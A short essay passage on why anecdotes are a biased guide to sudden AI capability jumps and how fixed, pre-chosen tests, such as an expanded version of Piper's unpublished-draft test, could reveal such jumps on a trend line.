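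Selection can also hide jumps. If an ability improves suddenly but nobody tries it, the jump goes unreported, and a developer that notices one internally may not disclose it. Users discovered that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess because they happened to try it. Anecdotes are therefore a poor guide to how often jumps happen, since they can lead to overestimates or underestimates. These errors probably don't cancel out, because a story has to be surprising to spread.

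An anecdote is still a good reason to run a test, provided the tester includes older models, as SecureBio did in virology. It is better to choose the test before there is an anecdote. Piper comes close to this by giving each new model an unpublished draft, which is why she could say that Opus 4.6 had failed a week before Opus 4.7 succeeded. Expanding her test to 50 writers of varying fame, with a few fresh texts from each and a fixed prompt, would produce a trend line on which a jump would be visible even if it surprised nobody.
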